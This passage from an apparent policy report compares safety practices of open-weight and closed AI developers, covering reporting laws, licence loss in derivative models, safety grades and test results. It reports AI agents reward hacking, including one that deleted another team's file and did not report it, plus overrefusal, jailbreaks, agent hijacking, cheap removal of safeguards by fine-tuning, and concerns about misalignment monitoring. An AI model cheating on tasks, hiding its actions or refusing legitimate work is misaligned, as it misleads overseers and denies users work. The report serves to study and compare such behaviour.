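The Forum's exchange could help an open-weight developer before release, when it can still train the model to resist the jailbreak. SAFE would be open to a wider range of organisations, including those that find and repair problems in the software around a model. Open-weight and closed developers already cooperate on repairs through Akrites, a Linux Foundation project for coordinating fixes to critical open-source software. Techzine lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the project's backers.

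### Reporting duties in law

Two American laws and the European Union's code of practice set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to governments. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main deadlines in the American laws. The EU code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with reporting duties that the EU's AI Act imposes.

| Rules | Who must report | Main deadline | Application to open weights |
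|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | No exemption |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Open models that pose systemic risk are included |

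SB 53 covers only severe events, including harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must alert an authority within 24 hours if an event poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries, so most of these categories would not apply to it.

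Signatories to the EU code report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

None of these rules treats open-weight developers more leniently for the same known incident, but those developers may have less to report. The deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved, and an open-weight developer may never learn of misuse on private machines. Reports under these laws will probably undercount incidents involving open-weight models, even if every developer obeys them. Rules about stolen weights also lose most of their purpose once anyone can download the weights.

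The EU code suggests that developers look for incidents in police reports, the media and research, and make it easy for users and other companies to report them. An open-weight developer can do all of this without seeing anyone's private requests.

### Tracing derivative models

To warn everyone affected by a flaw in an open-weight model, its developer also needs to reach users of derivative models. These are copies that other people modify and share, by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another. Hugging Face lets them name the original model, but this is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

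Restrictions on use can disappear in the same way. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. It used the models' descriptions, tags and names to identify more than a million links between models and their parent models.

They then looked for licences that forbid harmful uses, such as surveillance or making malware. Their software classified a licence as restrictive if it contained both language forbidding something and terms for particular harms, or if it referred to a known responsible-use licence. Among 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified, 96% of those the software flagged were restrictive, and it flagged 91% of the restrictive ones.

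The team followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that had such restrictions, over up to ten generations, and measured how many still showed a restriction in their public documents. The share fell by half about every 1.31 generations. On the fitted curve, about 59% of descendants still show a restriction after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether outsiders could tell from public information which rules applied to a model. By the seventh generation, outsiders could do so for only 9% of models, below the 20% cut-off the team had chosen. They call this limit the "governance horizon". The name may make the problem seem more distant than it is, because the share was only 38% after one generation.

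Merging models can weaken restrictions further. Merged models with both restrictive and unrestrictive parents received a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% for those whose parents with known licences were all restrictive. The gap remained after the team matched similar models, although differences in model age could still explain part of it.

For comparison, the team followed software packages on PyPI, a site for sharing Python code, starting with packages under a strict licence that requires derivative works to keep the same terms. On a scale where the original packages scored 1, licence restrictiveness fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to software packages having a machine-readable list of the packages they depend on. The comparison supports that explanation but does not prove it, because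 the two measurements were different and the strict software licence was designed to carry over.

The study shows that people lose track of the rules, not that they break them more often. A legal obligation still applies when its notice is missing, and people can misuse a model despite a visible notice. The study also covers only models that started with restrictions, and many models start without any. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with use restrictions on 17.8% of the models it examined, and a separate use policy on the 3.4% that belonged to Google's Gemma family.

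Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if a platform such as Hugging Face filled in missing licence information. When the platform copied restrictions from the ancestors of half the affected models, the seven-generation limit did not move, because many models had no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring every affected model to declare a licence, and treating a model as restrictively licensed when no ancestor had a known licence, worked better. At 75% enforcement, this moved the limit to about 20 generations on average, though the result varied widely between simulations.

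Another approach is to look for a model's origin in its weights. *modelDNA* describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights and estimates whether one model came from the other. It can return no answer when the evidence is too weak. A developer could use such a tool to find published derivatives of a flawed model and warn the people who share them, even if the derivatives' descriptions never mention the original. It would not find copies that people keep on private machines.

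## What developers have published and done

Several studies have counted or graded what AI developers publish about safety. Most group companies by country or by membership of an industry body, so comparing open-weight with closed developers means regrouping the results. Three mainly closed developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, score highest on testing and written policies. But xAI, which also keeps its leading models closed, scores about as badly as the open-weight developers. Open-weight models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests.

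### Safety results for Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, found that nine Chinese companies had published safety test results for 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

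| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

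The launch figure matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are released. A result published a month later can still help people decide whether to use the model.

SemiAnalysis measured what companies published, but they may also have tested their models privately or had others test them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, which invited Chinese companies to register models for testing in June and July 2026. The institute planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. A developer could take part in such a programme without publishing anything that SemiAnalysis would count.

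The percentages also depend on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, because the count includes small variants of the same model. If a company published a model in ten sizes and a safety report on only the largest, it would score 10%, while a company that published a single model with an equally good report would score 100%. Counting variants separately probably makes the Chinese companies look worse than counting model families would, but it cannot account for the whole result. Even if each of the 31 results covered ten releases, 64% of the releases would still have none.

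Starting the count in 2021 also lowers the share, because it includes models from before ChatGPT, when safety reports were rare everywhere. A count of only 2026 releases would better reflect current practice.

The sample mixes open-weight and closed models. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu pursued a closed strategy before it published the weights of some flagship models, and Alibaba offers some of its strongest models only through an API. The 3.6% is therefore a figure for Chinese companies, not for open-weight developers.

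Two further counts would make the result more useful. One would apply the same rules to American companies, including their small and specialised models, which get much less attention than their flagships. The other would split the existing 857 releases into downloadable and API-only models. If the same Chinese companies published results equally rarely for both, the low total would be weak evidence about the effect of openness.

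### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine Chinese and Western companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

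The table shows the overall results from the Summer 2026 edition and the grades in three of the six areas. The second column describes how each company released its leading models at the time; it is not part of the index.

| Company | Leading models | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
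| OpenAI | Closed | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | Mixed | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Mixed | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Closed | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Open-weight | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

On this scale an A is worth 4.0. The four closed developers average 1.90 and the three open-weight developers average 0.56. Both mixed companies fall in between. But xAI scores below Z.ai, and without xAI the closed average would be 2.32. With so few companies, moving one can change the averages a good deal.

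The risk assessment grades are the most useful for comparing norms. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the developer tried to bring them out, trials of how much a model helps people, outside testing and review, and rewards for reporting flaws. An open-weight developer can do nearly all of this before it publishes the weights. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F, though open release did not prevent them from doing better.

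Some other indicators put open-weight developers at a disadvantage from the start. One measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is far easier when customers can fine-tune a model only on the company's own servers. A low grade on this indicator may describe the risk fairly, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness.

The institute's own views also affect the indicators. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's survey. A developer that tests carefully but disagrees with the institute about superintelligence would lose credit. These are two of the 37 indicators, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

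The grades for safety frameworks show whether signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments kept their promise to publish a framework by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published one by the time of the index. Z.ai had also signed, under its earlier name, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it 16 months after the deadline. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one either, but they had not signed the commitments.

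The grades don't account for the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026 or DeepSeek's December policy, because both came after the evidence cutoff. DeepSeek's F for frameworks would be harder to justify now, but the case for a better grade is less clear because DeepSeek removed the policy summary from its website within a day.

### Transparency about how models are made

A model's published weights reveal little about how the company made it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing information about a model's training, properties and use. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier.

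IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, had the highest score in the index, at 95. xAI and the image company Midjourney, whose leading models are closed, had the lowest, at 14 each. The Future of Life Institute's grades might lead one to expect the opposite order. The members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index scored in the middle.

Not all open-weight developers are as transparent as IBM. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek four of the first 15 points, which concern training data. DeepSeek earned them for describing the source and purpose of its synthetic data and for explaining in general terms how and why it processes data. It missed the points for naming its public datasets, its licensed sources and the program that collects web pages for it. Someone had asked for that program's name on DeepSeek's public code page and received no answer.

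One of the missing points directly concerns safety. DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence and spam, but Stanford CRFM gave it no credit for explaining how the filters work. Filtering is among the few safeguards that stay with a downloaded model, so knowing what the developer removed is especially important to people who run the weights. The large closed developers have also been vague about their filters.

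Much of the index has little to do with dangerous capabilities. For example, a company can earn points for saying what it pays the people who label its data. A high score therefore shows that a company discloses a lot, which makes its safety claims easier to check, but not that its model is safe.

American open-weight developers can also publish brief documentation. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card for Thinking Machines' first open-weight model "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". The accompanying document on training data was even shorter, and said little more than that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties. Thinking Machines did describe its safety tests elsewhere, including the four outside organisations that took part, so a study of the model card alone would understate how much testing the company reported.

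### Missing tests of altered models

Safety reports for open-weight models often don't test how the model behaves after someone has changed it, which is the most important test for these models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, reviews what the technical reports cover for prominent open-weight releases, including language, image and video models. Most of the reports on frontier models contain no tests of tampering, such as further training, removing parts of the network or merging it with another model.

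The researchers knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by training it towards harmful behaviour. Thinking Machines has since reported similar tests of its Inkling models. The practice is best suited to open-weight models, but the earliest known example came from OpenAI, which mainly develops closed ones.

The omission matters because tampering is cheap. According to the paper, a safeguard may withstand thousands of steps of further training, but running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

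The list is a selection of prominent models rather than a random sample. It also includes no closed models, so it cannot show that closed developers do better. The finding is still strong evidence that open-weight developers report less than open release calls for. The review described earlier, of 37 open-weight model families released up to April 2026, found much the same.

### The White House commitments

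In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where a company's own public documents showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed 75.6% of the time, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

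OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Wang and colleagues did not separate open from closed developers. Meta, whose flagship Llama models were downloadable at the time, scored the same as Amazon and well above several companies that published no weights. IBM and Nvidia also released open-weight models. IBM matched the overall average of 53.3%, and Nvidia scored 50.0%.

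Meta's result looks even better without the indicators for model security. Three of the 30 indicators covered how a company protects its model weights, and Meta received none of those points. Excluding those indicators, Meta would have 20 of the remaining 27 points, the same as Microsoft. The security commitment also covers unreleased weights, so Meta still had something to protect, but protecting its flagship's weights would have been pointless because they were already public. The researchers were more generous with the watermarking commitment, giving full marks to companies that make no images or audio because it did not apply to them.

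Security scores were generally low. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure matches the individual scores it reports. Eleven companies scored zero, most of which do not mainly develop models. Some may have had good reasons to keep their security arrangements private.

The study is best read as a record of what companies disclosed in 2024. It includes no Chinese companies and does not cover the 2026 changes to models and policies. It treats a company that acts but publishes nothing the same as one that does nothing. Within those limits, it provides one counterexample, Meta, to the assumption that companies that publish weights neglect their other promises.

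### How models respond to harmful requests

Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies choose to publish. In SaferAI's 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not complete the cyber benchmark. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's account of a TechCrunch report.

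Both developers could have trained their models to refuse. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about it.

This contrast involves only one model from each side, so it supports limited conclusions. Refusing everything is not always the safest behaviour, as Hugging Face found when closed services would not analyse its attack logs. SaferAI also has a position on open-sourcing, and its executive director, Henry Papadatos, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

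A government test of the same model had more mixed results. CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits. But it reports that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models, which suggests that it does refuse some. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. It appeared to be better than those models at resisting agent hijacking too, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an AI agent. SaferAI's result of zero therefore applies only to the tasks it tested and does not show that Z.ai did no safety training.

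Other open-weight models refuse much more reliably. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports November 2025 tests by Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk. The company measured how often each model responded safely and how often it withstood jailbreaks.

| Model | Release | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Closed | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Open-weight | Over 99% | 100% |
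| GPT-4.5 | Closed | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | Open-weight | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct | Open-weight | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | Open-weight | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Open-weight | 87% | 32% |

An open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax matched Claude. The open-weight models ranged from 32% to 100% on jailbreaks, and Alibaba's two models differed by 52 percentage points. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to refuse well. But the scores are for unaltered models, and an attacker with MiniMax's weights could try to train the refusals away.

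A perfect score also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Until xAI and Google block these jailbreaks, their customers can get past the safeguards about as easily as if the models had been poorly trained to refuse.

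### Late reports and weaker promises from closed developers

Closed developers have also released models before publishing safety information. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Neither launch would have met SemiAnalysis' standard that a result be available by release. The consequences were less serious than for open weights, because both companies could have restricted the models after a bad test result. But customers deciding at launch whether to rely on either model were no better informed than someone downloading an undocumented open-weight model.

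The strongest companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have also retreated from earlier promises. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". These retreats are easy to see because the companies had published their pledges, so a company that never made such a pledge should not get credit for consistency.

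Written policies can also leave open the decision to release a model. The index criticises OpenAI because its leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety, and Google DeepMind because it is unclear which body could stop a release independently of senior executives. It is harsher on xAI, where the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a crossed risk threshold to a release decision. xAI still had a published framework, so its grade for frameworks was higher than Z.ai's even though its overall grade was lower.

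Anthropic, which has the highest overall grade, received a critical outside review in October 2026. METR examined the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

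Anthropic wrote a detailed report and let critics see material that the public could not, which is more than most open-weight or closed developers have done. But the review also shows that a safety claim can be documented in detail without being well supported. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI relied on a similar argument when it published the weights of gpt-oss.

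## Whether openness explains the differences

OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta have all released both open-weight and closed models. Comparing the two within one company is the best available test of how openness affects safety practice, because country, law and budget stay roughly the same. The results vary by company. OpenAI ran an extra test on its open-weight model, Google reported broader testing for its closed one, and Alibaba published almost nothing about the safety of either.

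### Companies that release both kinds of model

The table applies the same checks to three pairs of models from 2025.

| Company | Open-weight and closed model | Safety document at launch | Tests for dangerous abilities | Open model trained towards harm as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 | Both | Both | Yes |
| Google | Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 only | Both, but fewer for Gemma 3 | None reported |
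| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Max | Neither | None reported | None reported |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5 two days apart and judged both under its Preparedness Framework. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rated gpt-oss-120b below "High", even after training a copy to do harm. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

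OpenAI therefore published the weights of the weaker model and kept the stronger one on its servers. This difference in capability explains part of the difference in safeguards. But the choice of what to publish also reflects OpenAI's policy, since a "High" model needs protections that mostly work only on a server.

The two releases had much in common before that point. OpenAI filtered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from the training data for gpt-oss, using the filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model. It also trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. In the model card, OpenAI warns businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products. It called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build and run the systems around the model.

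OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard to fill part of this gap. TechInformed describes it as a pair of open-weight classifiers that check text against a policy the user writes and show their reasoning. OpenAI developed them from a tool it uses internally. Classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and running a reasoning model on every message takes time and computing power.

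Closed models can also get outside tests that would be valuable for open-weight ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the non-profit's tests of several versions of OpenAI's flagship, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio got access 22 days before the release. Within four days it reported that an early version, running without OpenAI's server-side classifiers, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. A week later OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

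Customers of the hosted model would not have noticed the flaw, because every version with the full production safeguards refused. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, no other safeguard would have blocked the requests it failed to refuse. So the same three weeks of outside testing would have protected more people if the model had been open-weight.

OpenAI also reported more kinds of biology test for GPT-6.2 than it had for gpt-oss. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicted the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it carried out simulated laboratory work. This is weak evidence that OpenAI takes more care with closed models, because GPT-6.2 came out 15 months after gpt-oss and is far more capable.

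#### Google

Google launched Gemma 3, an open-weight model, on March 12, 2025, with a technical report that included safety information. About two weeks later, it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, without a model card or other safety information, which reversed the usual pattern.

But Google tested Gemma 3 more narrowly. It gave the model multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and concluded that it had little knowledge of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google eventually reported tests of hacking, AI research and deception as well, and found that the model had crossed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Gemma 3 was much smaller and less capable, which is a good reason to run fewer tests but a weaker one for not testing fine-tuned versions, since anyone can fine-tune Gemma.

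Google's next open family, Gemma 4, shows another way open release changes what users get. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* offers the weights in two forms, one trained to follow instructions and a "pre-trained" one from before that stage. Developers usually teach refusals in the later stage, so someone who wants a model without them may be able to use the pre-trained form instead of removing them. OpenAI published only the finished form of gpt-oss, so open release did not require Google to offer the pre-trained weights.

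#### Alibaba and Meta

Alibaba's pair is the most informative because its two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's technical report for the open-weight Qwen3 and its announcement of the closed Qwen3-Max give scores for skills such as programming and mathematics, but none for the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. If Alibaba had left out those scores because Qwen3 was open, we would expect it to have published more about Qwen3-Max.

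Alibaba may have tested both models privately, and a single pair of models from 2025 can't establish what the company does now. It launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and again kept the weights private, according to Bloomberg. The SemiAnalysis count and the Future of Life Institute's index both had cutoffs before that launch, so neither can show whether Alibaba has become more open about safety as it has kept more weights private.

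Meta's models allow only a comparison over time. Meta published no framework assessment of its 2025 open-weight series. It then moved to a hosted model, Muse Spark, and also rewrote the framework. Even if the closed model were better documented, that would be weak evidence that openness explains the difference, because the policy and the capability changed along with the release method.

Among these companies, a model's developer predicts its safety documents better than whether its weights are public. The only clear effect of openness is that OpenAI ran an extra test, as risk alone would suggest, but Google and Alibaba did not.

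### How far closed developers differ from one another

Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, found very large differences in behavior among closed models. If being closed produced good safety practice, these models should behave alike. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to appear to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

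*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Model or group | Release | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.1% |
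| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open-weight | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Closed | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

The best open-weight model cheated less than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and the worst cheated less than Grok 4.7. But OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, and no open-weight model came close to the leaders. Openness is therefore a poor predictor of a model's cheating rate, though so far it has been a good predictor that a model won't have the lowest one.

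Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst open-weight models. Google's models share the same company, country and method of release, so something about the individual models must matter. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

Training is the most likely explanation. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the British institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the researchers found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and think the cause is how developers train and align their models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. Those rates come from hacking tasks, so they are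 not comparable with Gray Swan's.

Reward hacking is a useful measure here because it depends largely on how the developer trained the model. An open-weight developer can reduce it as easily as a closed one, and every copy of the model keeps the improvement. The measure is only indirect evidence about norms, though, because a low rate might come from a deliberate safety effort or just from better training for ordinary work, where customers also dislike agents that cheat.

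The exact order of the leading models is uncertain, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to developers and is building further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models it also ranks.

Models rank differently on other tests. The newest Gemini models are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, but attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public competition in November, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% for the hardest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

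Safeguards against deliberate misuse vary just as much among closed developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

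That is less than the roughly $1,200 that Vonk estimates it costs to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, although xAI and Google can still block the jailbreaks. Closed release lets developers build strong protections, but some build much weaker ones than others.

### Country, size and business

A company's country is the obvious alternative to openness as an explanation, and the two are hard to separate. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were both Chinese and open-weight. A study of popular open models would therefore mostly cover Chinese ones.

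Country of origin cannot explain two of the poor results. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, and Nvidia is American. Mistral, which is French, received the lowest overall score from the Future of Life Institute, below every Chinese company in the index. In contrast, an open-weight model from MiniMax, a Chinese company, matched Claude at resisting jailbreaks.

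A company's country explains what it publishes better than the openness of its models does. Alibaba was silent on safety for both its open and its closed model, and its overall score from the institute was almost the same as Z.ai's. Documentation for American open-weight models ranges from thorough, as with gpt-oss, to brief, as with Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling, but even Thinking Machines described tests on copies trained to be harmful. The evidence is thin because so few Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

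Some tests, such as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, are expensive, but a small laboratory can still run a weaker version, as Thinking Machines did. A lack of resources is therefore a fair excuse for an incomplete test but not for publishing nothing. Wealthy developers are not always careful either. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies, and xAI can afford to train frontier models, yet both received low grades for testing.

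A company's business model helps explain whether it publishes weights, but its effect on how carefully the company tests is less clear. xAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models, yet their grades differ widely.

Commercial customers may have more influence over developers than people who download weights for free. A bank buying an AI agent wants to know how often it cheats, and can ask the supplier for evidence before signing a contract. Someone who downloads the weights signs no such contract. Demand from customers would give closed developers a reason to publish tests even if they didn't care about catastrophic risk, and open-weight developers with large hosting businesses would have a similar reason.

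### Distance from the frontier

The more capable a model is, the more its developer risks by releasing it badly. OpenAI is the clearest example because it kept the same framework while its closed models improved. It rated GPT-5 "High" in biology and chemistry, and later gave all three GPT-5.6 models that rating in cybersecurity as well.

GPT-6 Astra received the first "Critical" rating in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said Astra needed stronger safeguards. All these models are closed, so openness cannot explain the increase in precautions.

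Open-weight developers show a similar pattern. Z.ai cited safety when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but not for the weaker GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's tiers explicitly tie precautions to capability. Much of the apparent difference between open and closed developers may therefore be a matter of timing, with open-weight developers adopting precautions some months later because their models become dangerous later.

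But distance from the frontier doesn't fully explain the differences. gpt-oss was behind the frontier and underwent one of the most demanding safety tests of any open-weight release. IBM's Granite models are further behind, yet IBM led Stanford's transparency index. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models, but it refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. If capability alone determined safety practices, Z.ai would have taken precautions with GLM-5.2 at about the same capability level as American developers did with their models.

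### What the law asks of each group

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some requirements. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

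The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks whether or not they publish the weights.

Whether a model counts as open-source also depends on its licence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that set conditions based on a user's size or require a separate commercial agreement. Z.ai's revenue clause for GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 would probably fail this test. This may matter little for models so large, since the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

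Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemma 4 family is dated July 31, two days before the Commission was due to gain the power to fine model developers. The timing suggests that Google published the summary because of the law. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, gave the summary 89 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness. A legal duty can lead a developer to publish documents about an open-weight model, although this one covers training data and not dangerous abilities.

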